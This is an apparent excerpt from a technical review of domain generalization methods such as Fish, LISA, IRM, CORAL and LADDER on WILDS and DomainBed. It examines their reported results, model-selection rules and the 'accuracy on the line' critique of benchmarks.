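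The most informative experiment is a control on FMoW, where Shi and colleagues ran Fish on random groups of training images instead of on years. An earlier version of the data split gave these results:

| Training method on FMoW | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 31.7 (1.0) |
| Fish, random groups | 33.4 (1.7) |
| Fish, real domains | 34.3 (0.6) |

Fish gained 2.6 points with the real domains and 1.7 with random groups, which have no domain differences to exploit. The 0.9-point difference is less than one standard error over three runs. In the synthetic test with coloured shapes, random groups removed the entire gain, so Fish can use domain labels when the only problem is one spurious colour per domain. On satellite images, most of its gain seems to come from another part of the procedure, perhaps the extra training stage or the way Fish averages several small steps.

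### LISA: mixing examples with the same label

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, pursued invariance without a penalty. Their method, LISA, trains on blends of pairs of examples. For two examples with inputs $x_i, x_j$ and labels $y_i, y_j$, it draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and forms

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

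This blending is an older technique called mixup, and LISA changes how the pairs are chosen. One version picks two examples with the same label from different domains. If it blends a tumour patch from a hospital with pink stains and one from a hospital with purple stains, the result has an intermediate colour but is still labelled "tumour", so colour reveals less about the label. The other version picks two examples with different labels from the same domain. The label then varies with the blend while the domain stays fixed, so the domain can't help predict the label.

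Averaging words makes no sense, so for text the blending can be done in the network's internal features. Yao and colleagues kept the benchmark's standard networks, including a ResNet-50 for RxRx1. Their comparison also includes two later relatives of IRM. V-REx penalizes the variance of the losses across domains, and IB-IRM combines IRM with a limit on how much information the features carry.

| Method | Camelyon17, accuracy | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | RxRx1, accuracy | Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy |
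|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 (6.4) | 32.3 (1.3) | 29.9 (0.4) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| V-REx | 71.5 (8.3) | 27.2 (0.8) | 7.5 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| IB-IRM | 68.9 (6.1) | 28.4 (0.9) | 6.4 (0.6) | 53.8 (0.7) |
| Fish | 74.7 (7.1) | 34.6 (0.2) | 10.1 (1.5) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| LISA | 77.1 (6.5) | 35.5 (0.7) | 31.9 (0.8) | 54.7 (0.0) |

V-REx and IB-IRM perform much like the older penalties. They match ERM on Camelyon17 and Amazon but are clearly worse on FMoW, and on RxRx1 their accuracy is about a quarter of ERM's. Fish also fails on RxRx1, a dataset that Shi and colleagues did not include.

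LISA is the first method here to beat ERM by more than the noise on several datasets. Its lead is 2.4 standard errors on Camelyon17 and about 3.9 on both FMoW and RxRx1. But LISA ignored the domain labels on all three. Yao and colleagues found that it worked best there when they paired examples with the same class label, regardless of hospital, year or batch. LISA did use the metadata on Amazon and CivilComments. On Amazon it gained 0.9 points, less than the effect of a single review on a reviewer's accuracy. On CivilComments it reached 72.6% accuracy in the worst group, 3.4 points more than equal sampling.

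LISA might still produce invariance without domain labels, because a randomly chosen example with the same class label often comes from another domain. Yao and colleagues tested this by comparing LISA with two other ways of pairing examples.

| Pairs that the method blends | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any two examples | 71.2 (5.3) | 34.2 (0.5) | 26.5 (0.5) | 53.3 (0.0) |
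| same label and same domain | 75.5 (6.7) | 32.2 (1.2) | 24.4 (0.2) | 53.8 (0.6) |
| LISA | 77.1 (6.5) | 35.5 (0.7) | 31.9 (0.8) | 54.7 (0.0) |

The LISA paper concludes that LISA's gains come from cancelling domain-specific information and not merely from more varied data. The RxRx1 results support this conclusion. Blending images within a batch lowered accuracy by 5.5 points compared with ERM, while LISA raised it by 2.0. The dataset has 125,510 images across 51 batches and 1,139 treatments, or about two images per treatment in each batch, so a random partner with the same label almost always comes from another batch. LISA was therefore mixing across batches even without the batch labels.

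The Camelyon17 results don't support the idea that LISA works by cancelling domain-specific information. Blending patches from the same hospital cannot cancel anything specific to that hospital, yet it produced 5.2 points of LISA's 6.8-point gain, and the remaining 1.6 points are about half a standard error. On FMoW, LISA scored 3.2 points above the published ERM score, and blending arbitrary pairs scored 1.9 points above it. The two blending controls scored too close to ERM to show with any confidence how much of LISA's gain there came from blending alone.

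Yao and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed features, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or ordinary mixup. The proof assumes a strong association between domain and label, like the one between colour and digit in Colored MNIST. They measured this association in the real data and found it much weaker in Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1 than in the other datasets. The benchmark's designers had removed it from Camelyon17 by balancing tumour and normal patches within every hospital. LISA's clearest wins on WILDS therefore came under different conditions from those the theorem assumes.

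### More invariant outputs without more accuracy

Yao and colleagues also measured how invariant the trained models were, which few comparisons do. On Camelyon17, they trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from a model's outputs, and they computed how far the distributions of outputs for the same label diverged between hospitals. Lower values on both measures mean more invariance.

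| Method | Hospital identified correctly | Divergence between hospitals | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.4% | 1.54 | 70.3% |
| IRM | 48.0% | 0.88 | 64.2% |
| IB-IRM | 48.4% | 0.76 | 68.9% |
| V-REx | 61.4% | 1.28 | 71.5% |
| Ordinary mixup | 52.8% | 0.79 | 71.2% |
| LISA | 45.2% | 0.72 | 77.1% |

LISA is the most invariant and the most accurate, which is why Yao and colleagues credit its success to invariance. The other methods do not follow that pattern. IRM and IB-IRM are more invariant than ERM on both measures but have lower average accuracy. The hospital is easiest to predict from V-REx's outputs, yet V-REx has the second-highest accuracy. With only six methods and noisy accuracies, the table can't establish how invariance and accuracy are related. It does make it less plausible that IRM failed because its penalty didn't change the model, since IRM's outputs became more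 alike across hospitals without the model getting better at finding tumours in a new one.

### The shrinking room for improvement on Camelyon17

The largest reported gain for an invariance method on WILDS is in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021). Its method reached 94.8% accuracy on the Camelyon17 test hospital using the benchmark's own code. Earlier published results were 73.3% for ERM, 60.9% for IRM and 59.2% for CORAL.

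The method first trains a second network to redraw images. This network splits an image into its content and a code for its appearance, and can then combine the content with another code, so that the same cells appear with different colours and brightness. The classifier next trains on the original images with a penalty for changing its prediction when the image is redrawn. If $\Delta$ is the average change in the predictions and $\gamma$ is the change that the researchers are willing to tolerate, the penalty weight $\lambda$ adjusts itself after each step:

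$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\Delta - \gamma)\big)$$

The penalty weight grows while the classifier is too sensitive to appearance and shrinks once it is not. This avoids the search over a fixed set of weights that CORAL and IRM needed.

The penalty compares two versions of the same patch. CORAL compares groups of different patches from different hospitals, so it can reduce its penalty by discarding information about the tissue. If the network works as intended, redrawing a patch leaves the tissue unchanged, so the classifier only has to ignore the stain. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* attributes the gain to the variation in colour and brightness that redrawing introduces. It also reports that redrawing changed the predictions of ERM and IRM classifiers far more than those of its own classifier. Training with IRM on three hospitals evidently did not teach the model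 to ignore staining.

The same method was less successful on FMoW, where it reached 52.3% accuracy compared with 51.3% for ERM. Satellite images from 2010 and 2017 differ in their buildings and roads as well as their colours, and redrawing an old image will not add the new buildings and roads. Two datasets are also a small sample, especially since the method's idea fits one of them so closely.

Baseline scores on Camelyon17 have since risen so far that a high score is no longer strong evidence for a method. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, reported 96.7% for their method, DCCL, but their ERM baseline reached 88.7%. That baseline used a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images, while the standard Camelyon17 network starts from random parameters. In *HypCBC* (2026), a paper on medical images, ERM reached 94.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation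 of 0.2 points. The paper's own method was within a standard deviation of the best methods at the test hospital.

| Source of the Camelyon17 result | Starting point of the ERM baseline | ERM | Best new method in the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | DenseNet-121, no earlier training | 70.3 | none above ERM |
| Yao and colleagues | the same published ERM result | 70.3 | 77.1 (LISA) |
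| Sagawa and colleagues, alignment methods only | DenseNet-121 with augmentation | 82.0 | none above ERM |
| Wei and colleagues | ResNet-50 with earlier training | 88.7 | 96.7 (DCCL) |

The lowest and highest ERM results in the table differ by 18.4 points, more than any of these methods gained over its own baseline. LISA's 77.1% was a good result in 2022 but would be a poor one next to the ERM model of Wei and colleagues. The baseline in *HypCBC* is higher still, and nearly equals the 94.8% that the redrawing method reached with a second network. That baseline scored higher at the test hospital than at the validation hospital (94.0% against 91.2%), the reverse of the original ordering, so the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose for its unusual appearance, is evidently not the harder one for every model.

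DCCL's eight-point gain over a strong baseline is still substantial. The method trains the network to give similar features to images with the same class label, even across domains, and to keep those features close to the original pretrained network's. It does not explicitly use domain labels. Wei and colleagues tested what domain labels would add on OfficeHome, an older dataset with photographs, clip art and other styles. One component of the method scored 70.4% when it paired images of the same class only within a domain. Pairing them from any domain raised the score to 71.8%, and using domain labels to pair them only across domains added another 0.1 points.

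On iWildCam, DCCL scored 32.7 and its ERM baseline 31.3. Wei and colleagues give no standard deviations for the WILDS results, but ERM's macro F1 has varied by 1.2 to 1.4 points between seeds in other comparisons, so DCCL's 1.4-point lead could be noise. PCL, a related method in the same test, gained 2.5 points on Camelyon17 and lost 1.1 on iWildCam.

*Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains all its models from scratch to keep pretraining from influencing the features. This matches the standard setting for Camelyon17 but not for iWildCam, where the published ERM score of 31.0 comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A fair baseline on iWildCam would be ERM trained from scratch on the same photos.

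### Reruns in 2026, and a move away from one rule for all domains

In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran ERM and IRM on FMoW and iWildCam with five seeds each and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They argue that the right prediction rule can differ between domains, and that a model should work out which training domains the new one resembles rather than rely on invariance.

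LADDER learns separate features for an image's content and its style. It uses a reversed gradient, as in DANN, to remove domain information from the content features, then fits a classifier on those features for each training domain. For a new domain, it averages the classifiers, giving more weight to the training domains whose style is most similar to that of the unlabelled test images. It doesn't retrain anything on the test images. The experiments also include ARM-CML, an earlier method that summarizes a group of unlabelled test images and gives the summary to the classifier as an extra input.

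| Method | FMoW, accuracy | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 (1.0) | 30.7 (1.9) | 42.3 (5.5) | 11.2 (1.4) |
| IRM | 46.7 (0.5) | 29.1 (1.8) | 34.6 (10.1) | 6.2 (1.1) |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 (0.4) | 29.5 (1.5) | 54.1 (1.0) | 14.7 (0.6) |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 (0.3) | 30.5 (1.2) | 44.4 (1.0) | 4.5 (0.3) |
| LADDER | 50.2 (0.3) | 31.5 (0.7) | 61.7 (1.8) | 11.6 (0.7) |

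IRM's results match those from 2021. On FMoW, its average accuracy was the same as ERM's, and its accuracy in the worst region was slightly lower. On iWildCam, its macro F1 was lower than ERM's by more than six standard errors. RDM, a 2024 method that matches the distribution of losses across domains, also scored below ERM on both official metrics, with 29.6% accuracy in the worst FMoW region and a macro F1 of 9.0 on iWildCam.

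LADDER's 3.5-point gain in average accuracy on FMoW is well above the noise level, but most of it comes from having several classifiers. Weighting them equally, which ignores the test images' style, already gives a 3.0-point gain. In the worst region, LADDER beats ERM by 0.8 points, less than one standard error. The ERM baseline is also weak. The original ERM models, which used a DenseNet-121, reached 53.0% on average and 32.3% in the worst region, both higher than LADDER's scores.

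The iWildCam scores are not comparable with the usual macro F1 of 31 or 32, because Jiang and colleagues trained on 64 cameras instead of 243 and gave rare species more weight in the loss. LADDER, which matches a new camera to similar ones, raised accuracy from 44.4% with equal weights to 61.7%, but its macro F1 was level with ERM's, so it seems to have improved only on the common classes. ARM-CML had the highest macro F1, 3.5 points or about five standard errors above ERM. A variant of LADDER that sets the weights separately for each photo came close, with 14.4. ARM-CML and the main version of LADDER use the camera labels at test time to group the unlabelled photos, so they benefit from differences between cameras that an invariance penalty tries to remove from the model.

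Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, keep the invariance but limit it to groups of similar domains. Their model contains several small subnetworks and learns which of them should handle each input, and the penalty aligns only those domains that rely on the same subnetwork. To justify this, they consider features $Z$ that maximize

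$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} I(Z;D \mid Y,\, D \in \{i,j\})$$

The first term measures how much information the features carry about the label. Each term in the sum measures how much information they carry about which of two domains an example came from, once the label is known. None of these terms can be negative, so adding a domain cannot raise the best achievable value. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the information perfectly invariant features carry about the label also cannot increase as domains are added.

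That is correct, but it doesn't show that more domains hurt performance on new data. A camera's background also carries information about the label in the training set, and the method is meant to remove it. As evidence that useful information is lost too, they show that test accuracy first rises and then falls as they add training domains. But they held the training budget fixed, so each domain received less training as the number grew, which could also make accuracy fall. The gains they report are on DomainBed, a collection of older domain generalization datasets with far fewer domains than iWildCam's 243 training cameras.

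## Was the comparison a fair test of invariance methods?

CORAL, IRM and similar methods may have performed poorly on WILDS because researchers tuned them badly, picked the wrong models after training, or tested them on shifts that invariance was never meant to handle. Later experiments address the concern about tuning fairly well and the one about model selection partly. The concern about the kind of shift is more serious, at least for IRM.

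### Settings chosen for ordinary training

Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and mostly reused them for the other methods. Adding a penalty changes the size of the gradients, so the best learning rate for ERM may not be the best for a method with a penalty. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned CORAL and DANN separately by random search, both scored below ERM on every dataset, but that comparison did not include IRM.

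The best evidence on IRM comes from DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced it five months before WILDS was published. The datasets include Colored MNIST, the drawings and photographs of PACS, and Terra Incognita's camera-trap photos from four locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time for testing and trained nine methods on the rest. For each method and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, trained a network with each, and picked one of the 20. They then repeated the whole study three times with new random draws, training 45,900 networks in total. Their standard errors therefore include variation from tuning, which the standard deviations in WILDS leave out.

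The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets under three rules for picking the network, which the next part explains.

| Method | ID validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

None of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. On four of the datasets, ERM also beat the best earlier published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning made the difference. Comparisons before DomainBed had therefore often favoured new methods by testing them against weak ERM baselines. They add that some of those methods might also improve with the same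 techniques.

Separate tuning seems to matter for IRM on camera traps. On iWildCam, its macro F1 was less than half of ERM's. On Terra Incognita, where IRM was tuned separately, it reached 47.9% accuracy and ERM 47.2%, a difference of less than one standard error. But Terra Incognita also has plenty of photos from each location, unlike iWildCam, so either the borrowed settings or the tiny domains could explain IRM's low score on iWildCam. Even with neither problem, IRM only matched ERM on Terra Incognita. On DomainNet, the largest of the seven datasets, IRM was still 5.5 points behind ERM, and Group DRO was 7.5 points behind.

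DomainBed's 20 random draws still cover IRM's options less thoroughly than ERM's, because IRM has a penalty weight to tune in addition to the settings the two share. A larger search might help IRM, though nothing in these results suggests a large gain on natural images.

### Picking a model without labels from the test domain

Every method needs a rule for choosing among trained models, and labels from the test domain are off limits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without such a rule is incomplete, because choosing settings requires an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They compared three rules:

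- **ID validation** uses held-out examples from the training domains.
- **Leave one domain out** trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and scores each on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average then go into a final model trained on all of the domains.
- **Test-domain validation** uses labels from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid way to benchmark, but it gives an idea of how much better selection could achieve.

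For ERM, selecting models on ID validation data beat leaving one domain out by 3.2 points on average. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 52.0% with ID validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. The gap averages only 0.8 points over the other six datasets. The result is therefore a weaker criticism than it first appears of WILDS, which selects models on OOD validation domains.

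The WILDS rule also differs from leave-one-domain-out validation. WILDS never trains on its validation domains, so it can score the same model that it later tests. Leave-one-domain-out validation scores models trained on fewer domains, then trains a new one. On Camelyon17, ERM reached 70.3% at the test hospital with OOD selection and 65.8% with ID selection. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if runs varied equally under both rules, but it gives no reason to prefer ID selection there.

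ID selection is also a poor choice for testing invariance, because it favors models that use any feature that works in the training domains. The next table shows this on Colored MNIST, with Terra Incognita for comparison. Each score is an average over the choice of test domain.

| Method | Colored MNIST, ID validation | Colored MNIST, test-domain validation | Terra Incognita, ID validation | Terra Incognita, test-domain validation |
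|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 58.5 | 47.2 | 52.7 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 57.6 | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 58.3 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 61.2 | 47.0 | 53.1 |

IRM had no advantage over ERM with ID validation, even on the dataset its inventors designed to demonstrate it, but led by 11.7 points with test-domain validation. The 20 random draws therefore included good IRM models, which were not selected under ID validation because they scored lower on the training domains.

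So a selection rule can hide a real benefit, and the OOD validation sets in WILDS were a sensible attempt to avoid that. The weakness on Camelyon17 is that the validation set contains a single hospital. Suppose that a method's accuracy at hospital $h$ is

$$A + B_h$$

where $A$ is its average over all possible new hospitals and $B_h$ is how far hospital $h$ departs from that average. With $K$ validation hospitals, the $B_h$ partly cancel, and the error they cause in estimating $A$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. With one hospital there is no cancelling, however many patches it supplies and however many seeds one runs.

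On Camelyon17, CORAL went from 1.3 points ahead of ERM at the validation hospital to 10.8 points behind at the test hospital, and IRM went from the same lead to 6.1 points behind. When the gap between two methods can shift by 12 points from validation to test, validation accuracy is of little use for choosing between penalty weights that may differ by two or three points. iWildCam has 32 validation cameras and Amazon has 1,334 validation reviewers, so chance differences between domains should matter less there, although Irie and colleagues found validation scores a weak guide on iWildCam too.

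The last column of the table suggests that even perfect selection would not have put the invariance methods ahead of ERM, at least for camera traps. When models were selected using labels from the test location, CORAL only matched ERM on Terra Incognita and IRM scored 1.8 points lower. IRM's small lead in average accuracy under this rule (69.2% against 68.9%) comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and it trailed ERM by 1.8 points over the other six datasets. Invariance methods did gain on some datasets. DANN beat ERM by 2.3 points on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and CORAL beat it by 1.5 on Office-Home, which mixes photographs with artwork and clip art. Better selection might produce gains of that size on WILDS as well.

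### When better models are better everywhere

An invariance method discards features that help in the training domains. This can only improve test performance if some of those features are harmful in the test domains, and there is evidence that on several WILDS datasets they mostly aren't.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line once both axes used the probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The relation is then

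$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ for all the models. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, for example, a model with 90% ID accuracy would have about 81.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% would have about 87.5%. Changing the network, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but hardly ever off it.

The fit depends on the dataset. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for.

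| Dataset | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17 | networks and simpler models, many seeds | no clear line |

On FMoW, a model's accuracy on images from before 2013 almost determines its accuracy on later ones. Whatever makes one model better than another on the old images also makes it better on the new ones, so a plot of the two accuracies is close to a rising line. If some models gained accuracy on the old images from a feature that hurt them after 2016, they would fall below that line, and the points would scatter or even slope downwards.

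Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. There are two classes, and the inputs in each have a normal distribution around a mean, $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In the new domain, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For any linear classifier that does not depend on $\Delta$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

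$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})\Big| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{p}}$$

where $p$ is the number of input dimensions. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier, so the shift hurts every classifier in about the same way and the right-hand side is close to zero. The result fails if someone chooses $\Delta$ with knowledge of the classifiers. A spurious feature that reverses is closer to this second case, because the shift then runs along a direction that the models rely on.

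Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this pattern to criticize the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Researchers use these benchmarks to find out whether a model depends on spurious features. If the shift doesn't make those features harmful, ordinary training wins by default and the benchmark is misspecified for that purpose. They derive conditions under which a shift does expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of the kind of failure such datasets miss. A classifier for collapsed lungs learned to look for chest tubes, because many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed one. Doctors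 insert the tube after the diagnosis, so the classifier would fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

The argument is sound but limited. By its standard, FMoW and, less clearly, iWildCam are poor tests of whether a method removes spurious features. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on what it was meant to test. WILDS was designed to test whether existing methods help with shifts that users actually face. If few features become misleading when satellite images get newer, an invariance penalty has little to offer there, and the reported lack of gain is correct, though it can't be extended to the chest-tube case.

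A straight line doesn't prove that spurious features are absent, either, because it describes how models differ from one another. If every ordinary model relied on the same harmful feature to a similar extent, they could all lose accuracy together and still line up. An invariance method that dropped the feature would then land above the line, and Miller and colleagues recommend looking for models that do. They knew of no useful model that landed substantially above the line on FMoW without extra training data. CORAL's results are consistent with this, since it trailed ERM by the same margin on the old and the new images.

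A method needs both a position above the line and a higher OOD score than ERM, because a model can also move above the line by getting worse. For example, the earlier model has 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy on a two-class task. If coin flips replaced half of its answers, its accuracies would fall to 72.5% and 68.8%. The line predicts 66.2% OOD accuracy for a model with 72.5% ID accuracy, so the damaged model would sit 2.6 points above it.

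### Camelyon17 and the patches where better models do worse

The misspecification argument is weaker for Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the test hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, which suggests that some models depended on colours or textures that changed between hospitals. A method that ignores such features could therefore improve accuracy on Camelyon17, but CORAL did clearly worse than ERM there.

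Part of the spread may arise because many patches come from the same slide and look alike, so a model tends to get whole groups of them right or wrong together. The 85,054 test patches then provide much less independent information than the same number of unrelated patches would. Miller and colleagues imitated this with everyday images by building a test set from slightly altered copies of a few originals, and OOD accuracy became much more variable.

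Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful features inside datasets that seem harmless on average. For Camelyon17, they trained 944 models on patches from three hospitals and recorded which patches from the other two each model classified correctly. They then used an optimizer to search for a large set of patches on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. To guard against chance results, they measured this correlation on models not used in the search.

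They found such a set at both hospitals, with 35,000 of 129,838 patches at one and 60,000 of 146,722 at the other. On these patches, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was −0.3 or lower. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random sets of patches and was near zero on the patches that models misclassified most often, so the selected patches are not simply the hardest ones. About half of the OOD comments in CivilComments and about a quarter of the photos in Terra Incognita formed similar sets.

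The two hospitals must be two of the three official training hospitals, because their sizes don't match those of the hospitals WILDS uses for validation (34,904 patches) and testing (85,054 patches). The finding therefore applies to the Camelyon17 data but not directly to the official test score.

It is also unclear what the selected patches have in common. A model that predicts "tumour" less often does better on normal patches and worse on tumour patches, so a change in how readily models predict "tumour" could produce a set like this without any misleading feature. In a similar experiment on chest X-rays, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same share of healthy patients in the selected set as in the whole (39% and 38%), which counts against that explanation for the X-rays. They acknowledge that Camelyon17 has too little metadata to explain its selected patches easily. Their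 models also differed in architecture, pretraining and settings, but not in whether they used an invariance penalty, so we can't tell from the experiment whether IRM or CORAL would have done better on those patches.

If spurious features do cause these failures, a fairer test would score methods on such patches separately. That might help IRM more than the alignment methods. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, where a spurious feature is known to mislead models, and gave the methods very little unlabelled target data. Most of the existing methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes the weakness of DANN and similar methods to matching the overall distribution of inputs, which can align backgrounds or colours instead of the relevant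 objects. In DomainBed, too, CORAL and DANN did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST, even with labels from the test domain. The wrong kind of shift is therefore a weak explanation for the alignment methods' results on WILDS, though it may explain IRM's.

### Wrong labels and mismatched scores

The mislabelled empty frames in iWildCam work against invariance. An empty frame labelled "curassow" shows only background, so a model trained on it learns to link the background to the bird. On a familiar camera, that link can raise the model's ID test score. On a new camera, a model that correctly answers "empty" for such a frame is marked wrong.

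Errors in the test labels affect every method's score. If a tenth of the labels were wrong and the errors were unrelated to the method, a true difference of 2 points in accuracy would shrink to roughly 1.8. That could help hide a small advantage, but it could not produce IRM's 15.9-point deficit in macro F1.

Noise in the training labels can do more damage. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the usual relation, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. The pretrained iWildCam models still follow a fairly tight upward line, so the noise there is probably too weak to have this effect.

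A fair complaint about FMoW is that its training domains didn't match its scored groups. The methods received the year, but the official score depended on accuracy in Africa. Average accuracy on later images better suits a method that compares years, but ERM led CORAL and IRM on that too. On Amazon, where the domains and the scored groups are both reviewers, the invariance methods did no better.

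### What Colored MNIST has that WILDS lacks

IRM's success on Colored MNIST shows that, to outperform standard training, an invariance method needs data with a feature that predicts the label well in training but poorly in the test domain. In training, colour predicts the label 85% of the time on average and shape 75%, so the model with the highest training accuracy follows colour whenever the two disagree. In the test domain, colour is right only 10% of the time. A model that uses shape instead of colour is therefore 10 points less accurate in training but 65 points more accurate in the test domain.

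The result depends on how often colour is right in the test domain. If it were right 80% of the time, as in one of the training domains, the colour rule would score 80% and the shape rule 75%, so ordinary training would do better. Invariance helps only when colour is right less than 75% of the time. For a real dataset, nobody knows the equivalent numbers in advance, and the people who build a benchmark can't set them.

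The training domains matter as much as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments that added a domain to Colored MNIST. When colour in the extra domain was correlated with the label in the usual direction, but less strongly, the tested methods still did far worse in their worst domain than in a typical one. When the correlation was reversed, most of that difference disappeared. A benchmark's choice of domains can therefore make the task nearly impossible or fairly easy.

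A fair test of invariance on real data would need evidence that some feature predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test domains. A negative correlation, or none, between ordinary models' accuracy in the training domains and in the test domains would be a useful sign. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change one relation in the data and leave others alone. The feature would also have to predict the label better in some training domains than in others, or methods could not use the domain labels to detect the problem. Each method would need its own hyperparameter search that includes a penalty weight of zero, and an ERM run with the same domain sampling for comparison.

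Camelyon17 could already support a better test than the official one. Its five hospitals allow 20 ways to choose one for testing and one for validation, leaving three for training. Running all 20 would show how often CORAL's result at the official test hospital recurs at other hospitals. With ten seeds each, this would take 200 runs per method and setting.

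## Why did the invariance penalties not help?

An invariance penalty can fail because it removes useful features, because there are too few training domains to expose the harmful features, or because each domain has too little data to compute the penalty reliably. Each cause would affect the scores differently. Removing useful features should lower a model's scores on familiar domains as well as new ones. With too few domains, a method should score about the same as ordinary training (ERM), since it keeps the same harmful features. An unreliable penalty should lower scores most where domains or batches are small.

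### Some features that vary between domains are useful

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that part of the background helps identify animals at new cameras, even though the background varies between cameras. The usual argument for invariance contrasts the background with an animal's shape, which is the same at every camera. The paper sorts features by whether they vary between domains, and by whether they are related to the label across all possible domains and not only in the training sample.

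| | Related to the label across all domains | Unrelated to the label across all domains |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in every domain | object features, such as the animal's shape | noise, such as the direction the animal faces |
| Varies between domains | robust domain-dependent features, such as habitat | spurious domain-dependent features, such as the number of trees in view |

Full invariance removes all features that vary between domains, including those that help prediction. In iWildCam, some cameras stand in dry Kenyan savanna and others face Guatemalan forest. Wild elephants live in Kenya but not in Guatemala, so the habitat narrows down the possible species, which matters most when the animal is blurred or half hidden. In Camelyon17, the hospitals differ in both stain colour and cancer stage, but only stain colour is spurious. Most patients at two of the training hospitals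 have an earlier stage, called pN1, while nearly half of those at the third have the later stage pN2. The stage reflects the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes, and it correlates with other visible features of the tumour tissue. CORAL penalizes differences between hospitals in the averages of these stage-related features, just as it penalizes differences in average colour.

Gao and colleagues measured how much habitat information helps by cutting animals out of the training photos and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Macro F1 on new cameras was 1.8 points lower when the backgrounds came from any camera than when they came only from cameras that had recorded the same species. In a similar experiment with bird recordings, the drop was 4.1 points. But pasting onto any background beat training on the original photos by 4.5 points. Part of that gain may come from more varied images,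 but it suggests that the backgrounds in iWildCam hurt the model more than they help overall. The loss of habitat information could therefore lower an invariance method's score by a couple of points, but it can't explain IRM's 15.9-point deficit.

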